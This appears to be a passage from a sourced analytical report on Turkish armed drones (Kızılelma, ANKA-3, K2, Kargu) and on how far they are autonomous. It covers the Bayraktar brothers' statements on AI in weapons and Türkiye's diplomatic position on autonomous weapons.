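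Indonesia is the Kızılelma's first export customer. On 6 May 2026, Baykar and the Indonesian company Republikorp announced an agreement for 12 aircraft, with deliveries from 2028. Kadidal and Sharma (2026) report in *SAHA 2026* that the agreement allows for an increase to 48 aircraft and that the current proposal includes maintenance facilities in Indonesia. Republikorp is also Baykar's partner in the Indonesian Akıncı venture.

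At a Turkish Aerospace conference, Selçuk Bayraktar said he aims to build 100 Kızılelma a year and put current output at 250 TB2s and 60 Akıncıs a year (Δημητράτος, 2026, *100 μη επανδρωμένα μαχητικά αεροσκάφη ετησίως θέλει να παράγει η τουρκική Baykar*). Experts consulted by the state broadcaster for TRT Haber's *Türkiye’nin yeni 'kızılelması'* thought the goal very demanding but possible.

Baykar's recent forecasts are a reason for caution. In January 2026, the head of its test centre expected the company to deliver 120 more Akıncıs by the end of the year, twice the annual rate that Bayraktar gave in November. Engines could also limit production. Unless Baykar finds an alternative, building 100 aircraft a year would require at least as many jet engines from a manufacturer in a country at war.

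### The "world first" claims

Baykar has announced a world first at almost every stage, and some of these claims are sounder than others. When it announced the Gökdoğan shot, the company wrongly wrote that "no other unmanned platform has achieved air-to-air firing capability to date". TWZ reports that an American Predator fired a Stinger missile at an Iraqi MiG-25 in 2002, before the MiG shot the Predator down, and that a Reaper destroyed a target drone with a heat-seeking Sidewinder in a 2017 test.

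Baykar also makes the narrower claim that Kızılelma was the first uncrewed fighter to hit a jet-powered target with a beyond-visual-range missile. This claim holds up better, as there is no public record of an earlier case, although secret tests are possible. Soon after Kızılelma's test, in December 2025, Australia's MQ-28, which Boeing developed, destroyed a target drone with a radar-guided AIM-120. The American YFQ-44A fired the same type of missile at a target in July 2026. Boeing said that authorisation for the MQ-28's shot came from a crewed E-7A radar aircraft, but Baykar did not disclose how Kızılelma's shot was authorised.

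Two of Boeing's X-45As, experimental American combat jets, flew together under the control of one operator in August 2004, about two decades before the Kızılelma formation flight. In February 2005, a pair on patrol received an alert about a simulated air-defence site. Their software worked out which aircraft was better placed to attack, given its position, fuel and notional weapons, and a pilot on the ground consented to the strike. Baykar may still be right that two Kızılelma flew the first *close* formation between uncrewed fighters, but their patrol did not include a target for the aircraft to divide between them, as the X-45A test did. Anadolu Agency also describes an earlier flight, by a Kızılelma and an Akıncı in April 2023, as the first close formation by two uncrewed aircraft.

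Baykar most recently claimed that Kızılelma is the first uncrewed fighter to enter service anywhere. China put its GJ-11 into service in 2025, according to Al-Monitor. The GJ-11 is a stealthy flying wing, and Newdick distinguishes such aircraft, which mostly attack ground targets, from drones designed for air combat. By that distinction, Baykar can argue that the GJ-11 is not a fighter.

The American comparison is closer. The US Air Force designated the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A as fighters in March 2025 and ordered both into production in June 2026. The first aircraft reached its Experimental Operations Unit in September, two months before the Turkish handover. That unit is still working out tactics, so it is reasonable not to count the delivery as operational service. But Türkiye has released no information about what its three aircraft are ready to do.

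### ANKA-3

ANKA-3 is a tailless flying wing, a shape that reflects less radar energy. It first flew on 28 December 2023, for 70 minutes, according to Yaylali (2023). The table compares it with Kızılelma, using figures from the manufacturers and from Army Recognition's *Türkiye Positions ANKA III Stealth Combat Drone for Production*.

| | Kızılelma | ANKA-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum take-off weight | 8,500 kg | 6,500 kg |
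| Payload | 1,500 kg | 1,200 kg |
| Top speed | Mach 0.9 | About Mach 0.7 |
| Endurance | More than 3 hours | Up to 10 hours |
| Main role | Air combat and strike | Strike and reconnaissance |
| Status in 2026 | First three delivered | Prototypes flying, design complete |

ANKA-3's longer endurance suits an aircraft that waits over defended territory, gathers information on targets and bombs them. It can also carry air-to-air missiles, but its makers prioritize stealth and deep strike. It has released a TOLUN guided weapon from its internal bay, and Küre Ansiklopedi cites a Turkish Aerospace announcement that the aircraft successfully fired the LGK-82 guided bomb.

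Turkish Aerospace also appears to want ANKA-3 to launch other drones. *Paris Air Show 2023* (Wise and Parakala, 2023) reported that a model at the show carried a Süper Şimşek, a small jet drone. Army Recognition's early 2026 account of the test programme does not mention a release in flight.

The main claim about ANKA-3's autonomy concerns teaming with other aircraft. Grey Dynamics' *Anka-3* reports that another aircraft controlled ANKA-3 in a test and calls this a first for any drone, but The Aviationist lists foreign examples that seem to contradict this. At a Saudi arms fair in early 2026, Turkish Aerospace showed ANKA-3s working under supervision around a crewed fighter. Army Recognition infers that the pilot would keep the decision on identification and engagement where the rules of engagement are tight, which leaves open who would decide under looser rules.

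Turkish Aerospace expects the air force to order more than 50 ANKA-3s. Like Kızılelma, the aircraft currently depends on a Ukrainian engine, though the Turkish TF6000 could eventually replace it.

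## Selçuk Bayraktar's statements on autonomy and Türkiye's position on autonomous weapons

Selçuk Bayraktar studied formation flight about two decades before two Kızılelma flew side by side. According to *SELÇUK BAYRAKTAR*, Baykar's official biography of him, he did his first master's degree at the University of Pennsylvania from 2002 to 2004. His research there included what Baykar calls the world's first formation-flight experiments with uncrewed aircraft. At MIT, where he earned a second master's degree in 2006, he worked on automatic control for helicopters making aggressive manoeuvres, such as landing nose-up. His research at both universities was about controlling how aircraft move rather than selecting targets.

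### Selçuk Bayraktar's statements from 2022 to 2026

In his essay *A Cross-Generational Expedition to the Future*, from about 2022, Bayraktar argues that how and why people build something matter more than what they build. His main example is a ventilator that Baykar and three other companies put into production during the Covid-19 pandemic. He calls it a "soulless machine" and writes that the effort to help patients in poor countries gave it meaning. He also praises the TB2 for its part in Azerbaijan's victory in Karabakh but does not discuss which decisions an armed aircraft should leave to people.

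Bayraktar came closer to that subject in August 2023, when the Demirören news agency interviewed him at a TEKNOFEST rocket competition in central Anatolia. He chairs the board of TEKNOFEST, a technology festival. According to Daily Sabah's *Baykar CTO highlights role of AI in unmanned technologies* (2023), he said Baykar's AI research was "not intended to completely replace humans, especially on armed platforms". He said it was meant to make flying safer and to help aircraft perceive and understand their surroundings.

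The word "completely" can be interpreted broadly. Software that detects and labels targets helps the aircraft interpret its surroundings, and an operator who approves a shot because of that label is still involved. Bayraktar was also describing an intention, not a rule, and he did not say who gives the order to fire.

At TEKNOFEST in Adana in October 2024, Bayraktar said that the most significant use of AI today was the destruction of civilians. He compared the technology with nuclear energy, which people first used in atomic bombs. TRT World's *AI's potential misused to destroy civilians, warns Türkiye's TEKNOFEST head* quotes him calling it "unacceptable for AI to be used to kill swaddling babies". He also spoke about the deaths of children in Gaza and the pager explosions in Lebanon the month before, which Beirut and Hezbollah blamed on Israel.

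The pagers contained hidden bombs and did not depend on AI. He therefore seems to object to killing civilians with technology in general, and that objection would apply equally to a strike a person had approved.

At the start of 2026, Bayraktar promised rapid progress in "AI-powered swarm technology on all our platforms", according to the news site Hispanatolia. On 13 June he spoke at the Türkiye Artificial Intelligence Summit in Istanbul, where President Erdoğan presented a national AI plan. He mainly criticized large technology companies, calling their "techno-capitalist dominance" a greater threat to independence than armies on the border. According to TRT World's *Baykar chief warns of threat posed by AI-driven tech monopolists*, he urged allied countries to build open-source AI that they could audit. He also wanted open source to be a strict condition for critical systems bought from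 outside, which would include Baykar's own code if an air force applied the condition to armed drones.

Anadolu Agency carried more of the speech in Turkish, including a passage about machines. Bayraktar said that machines do not suffer, feel longing or ask why, and that technology in the hands of a "synthetic human" without mercy becomes a tool of destruction. He was warning about both machines and people who become like them. In the same speech, he listed autonomous drone swarms among the achievements of Türkiye's young engineers. He also placed human consciousness above "the speed of the machine", but he was talking about the goals of the national technology movement, not human control of weapons.

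His tone was very different less than three weeks later, when delegations from the Turkish parliament and the NATO Parliamentary Assembly visited Baykar. He told them that uncrewed aircraft will replace all of the world's roughly 15,000 fighters, "probably within 30 years". He compared Kızılelma to the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Haber7's *Muharebe havacılığında devrim! Bayraktar* (2026) quotes him describing the aircraft: "This is a robot. A monster. Very dangerous. Cheap." He said that a fighter pilot may need ten years of training and has a family to lose, while engineers can copy software almost instantly.

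The chess comparison works for speed and skill, but chess has fixed rules and both players can see every piece, while a combat aircraft may have to work out whether the object it has detected is an airliner. Bayraktar also said that an uncrewed fighter needs no training flights because it is flown by a computer, yet Kızılelma's ground operators still train for five months. His forecast is about pilots in cockpits, and an air force could retire all of them and still require someone on the ground to approve each shot.

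On 4 October 2026, at TEKNOFEST in Şanlıurfa, Bayraktar said that theology underlies the debate about AI and criticised an intellectual hegemony that treats people as instruments, according to Haberler's *Selçuk Bayraktar, yapay zeka tartışmalarının temelinde teolojinin yattığını söyledi* (2026). The 2023 interview still appears to be the closest he has come to addressing who decides to fire.

### Haluk Bayraktar's forecasts

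Selçuk's brother Haluk has said more about giving tasks to machines. His clearest account of how Baykar expects air forces to use Kızılelma is in the Atlantic Council's *Q&A with Haluk Bayraktar*, an interview from around 2025. Baykar envisions the aircraft "operating on its own with a fleet control system" and a small number of operators. Haluk does not see it as a loyal wingman, although it could in theory fly with crewed fighters.

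He added that AI would "assist with delegation of command" but did not elaborate. This could mean that one operator gives a general instruction and the aircraft divide up the flying, or that software makes choices a commander would otherwise make, perhaps including which target to attack.

Like Selçuk, he expects uncrewed aircraft to replace the world's crewed fighters, which he put at about 13,000. He was more cautious, giving no deadline and conceding that "one cannot prove that point just yet". He also thought three to five uncrewed aircraft might replace each crewed fighter. One person can closely supervise only a limited number of aircraft, so growth on that scale would create pressure to automate more decisions.

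In October 2025 he gave a longer timetable to Ukraine's state news agency, Ukrinform, which published it in *Our relationship with Ukraine goes well beyond a simple trade agreement* (2025). He expects armed forces to move from individual aircraft to networked swarms within ten years, with Baykar designing the AI that serves as their "brain". Within 20 years, he says, people and machines may think and debate together as teammates. This is hard to reconcile with the view Selçuk expressed eight months later that a machine never asks why.

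### The K2 loitering munition

Baykar's K2 is a hard case for the 2023 position because Baykar designed it to destroy itself on its target. It weighs 800 kg at take-off and carries a 200 kg warhead. Baykar's *K2 KAMIKAZE UAV TAKES THE FIELD* (2026) gives a range of more than 2,000 km and an endurance of more than 13 hours. When jamming blocks satellite positioning, the aircraft is supposed to estimate its position by scanning the terrain with its cameras. A K2 could therefore reach its target many hours after launch, in a place where its operator can no longer contact it.

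Baykar showed the K2 in four stages during 2026.

| Date | Aircraft | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 13–14 March | Five K2s | Formation flights over the Gulf of Saros |
| 17 April | Five K2s and ten Sivrisinek, a smaller loitering munition | Formation flights, then dives toward set coordinates |
| 1 August | Ten K2s | Formation flight and landing |
| Announced 5 December | One K2 | Release of a live munition, then return to base |

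Selçuk Bayraktar published the video of the August flight. Quwa's *Baykar Doubles K2 Kamikaze Drone Swarm to Ten Aircraft* reports that the ten aircraft took off together, held their relative positions and landed in a coordinated sequence. Onboard algorithms kept each one in place without constant operator input. Odoğlu (2026), in *Baykar'a ait K2 Kamikaze İHA'lar, sürü formasyonunda uçuş gerçekleştirdi*, also describes a formation flight and a landing, with no attack. The software did much the same job as in the Kızılelma formation flight, with five times as many aircraft, though slower ones. The test does not show who would approve a strike.

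Baykar's accounts of the K2 tests do not mention whether a person must approve each attack. Quwa cites independent coverage that describes a human on the loop. That description matches Army Recognition's *Baykar's K2 Kamikaze Strike UAV Swarm Patrol Test Reshapes Autonomous Air Warfare*, in which the analyst Teoman Nicanci infers from the formation tests that operators would supervise the mission while the swarm handles its own formation, spacing and patrol pattern. Those tasks all concern movement, so even if he is right, it is still unclear who approves an attack.

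Baykar advertises more autonomy than its tests have shown. In a March post reproduced by Army Recognition, it said the K2 had AI image-based navigation, targeting and engagement. After the April demonstration, Baykar (2026) announced that the K2 and Sivrisinek had shown "automatic target detection and automatic strike capabilities". But the same release describes both types diving on "designated coordinates", which requires no target detection. The K2 also aborted its attack dive, according to Daily Sabah's *Turkish powerhouse Baykar unveils next-generation AI-powered drones*.

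Baykar says its Sivrisinek munitions can instantly share the targets they detect, so if one mislabels a truck, the others could receive the error too. According to BlackSeaNews, Haluk Bayraktar announced in October 2026 that 20 Sivrisinek had flown as a swarm at Polatlı, near Ankara, and that ten had split off and hit their targets. He did not explain in the statement how the ten received their targets.

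In the December test, the K2 dropped an AZAK E6 munition, hit its target and flew home, according to Anadolu Agency's *K2 Kamikaze İHA, kamikaze kullanımına yeni bir boyut kattı*. This ability to return may make human control easier, because Baykar could program the aircraft to fly back when it loses its link or cannot confirm its target. Baykar has not disclosed what the K2 does when the link fails, and the announcement of the test did not name who approved the munition's release.

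### Whether his position has shifted

Selçuk Bayraktar's position has arguably shifted. In 2023 he named flight safety and perception as the uses of AI. Three years later his company was advertising AI for targeting and engagement, on a weapon whose tests he publicised himself. He had also offered reassurance in 2023 that AI would not completely replace people on armed platforms, but in July 2026 he called the human element the most costly part of a combat aircraft and presented its absence as an advantage.

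However, Bayraktar's 2023 remark did not rule out autonomous attack, so nothing he has said since contradicts it outright. When he made it, Baykar was already building uncrewed aircraft, and Kızılelma had been flying for eight months. The April dives used set coordinates, so a person may have chosen every target. In June 2026, he still described human consciousness as superior to machines.

Baykar's products and marketing have clearly changed, and the 2023 description of its AI work no longer fits what the company says it sells. It is much harder to judge whether Bayraktar's view on firing decisions has changed, because he had not previously stated a clear one. A firm statement on whether an operator must approve each K2 strike would settle the matter.

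### Türkiye's diplomatic position

Türkiye has endorsed human control in principle but has not supported a ban on autonomous weapons. At UN talks on conventional weapons in Geneva in April 2018, it declined to back a ban treaty because it considered fully autonomous weapons "an issue which is still hypothetical". It had also affirmed the "need for human control and accountability". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) quoted both positions in a letter to Foreign Minister Mevlüt Çavuşoğlu.

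The two positions are compatible only while the weapons do not exist, because a government can then support human control without deciding how much control is enough. That is harder once its own companies advertise automatic target detection and strike.

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, by 152 votes to 4. Türkiye was among the 11 countries that abstained, even though the text was fairly mild. It expressed concern and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, but it did not ban anything.

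States at the Geneva talks agreed in November 2026 to start drafting rules. The talks work by consensus, so Türkiye, as a party to the underlying convention, could have blocked the decision and did not. That does not show whether Türkiye wants binding rules or would accept a requirement that a person approve each attack.

In its 2019 letter about STM's Kargu, the campaign asked whether Türkiye intended to let the weapon fire on targets that it had identified, tracked and selected itself, and how the government would prevent this. In a promotional video, STM advertised the weapon's ability to attack autonomously once someone had entered the target's coordinates. The company had also told the newspaper Hürriyet that it would use AI and facial recognition to locate targets. A person still chooses the target when entering coordinates, but with facial recognition, software could do part of the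 identification.

The letter also cited a December 2018 Ipsos survey in 26 countries. Opposition to weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention was highest in Türkiye, at 78%, with 12% in favour. The poll predates the wars that made Turkish drones a source of national pride, so opinion may have changed.

In 2016 Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the campaign, asked about towers that Aselsan was building along the Syrian border. A newspaper had reported that the towers would carry machine guns and activate if anything came within 300 metres. In a March 2017 reply that covered only the towers, Ufuk Güneş of Türkiye's mission in Geneva said that the project would contain no autonomous weapon and that Türkiye did not plan to install weapons at all.

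### Kargu-2 in Libya and the 20-drone swarm

In March 2021, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported on fighting a year earlier, when forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar were retreating from Tripoli. The panel wrote that armed drones, or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", had hunted them down. It called the weapons' ability to attack without a data link "fire, forget and find".

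This wording is ambiguous. "Find" suggests that the munition searched for its own targets, but the panel also wrote that the weapons "remotely engaged" the convoys, and it did not identify a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 chose whom to hit. The missing data link does not settle the matter, because a munition flying to preset coordinates does not need one either. The report is good evidence that Kargu-2 was in Libya, but weaker evidence that it selected people by itself.

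STM's assurance that an operator carries out precision strikes is harder to reconcile with a newer test. TurDef's *Single-drone era ends as STM tests live swarm strike* describes 20 Kargu flying to a target area at Polatlı under one operator's supervision, splitting into three groups and attacking several targets at once with live ammunition. Yeni Akit's *20 KARGU'luk sürü Ateş Serbest-2026 Tatbikatı'nda hedefleri gerçek mühimmatla imha etti* (2026) also reports that 20 Kargu attacked autonomously under a single operator at a military exercise in October.

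TurDef's Özgür Ekşi and Kaan Azman interpret the arrangement as a human on the loop rather than in it. They expect such a swarm to divide up targets itself and to continue with its last orders if it loses contact, but note that the limits of this behaviour are not public. In their view, the arrangement keeps the weapon under human oversight and makes its export easier to defend.

The campaigners demanded meaningful human control over selecting and attacking targets. One supervisor might not be enough to meet that demand, because a person has very little time to notice and stop a mistake when three groups of munitions dive at once.
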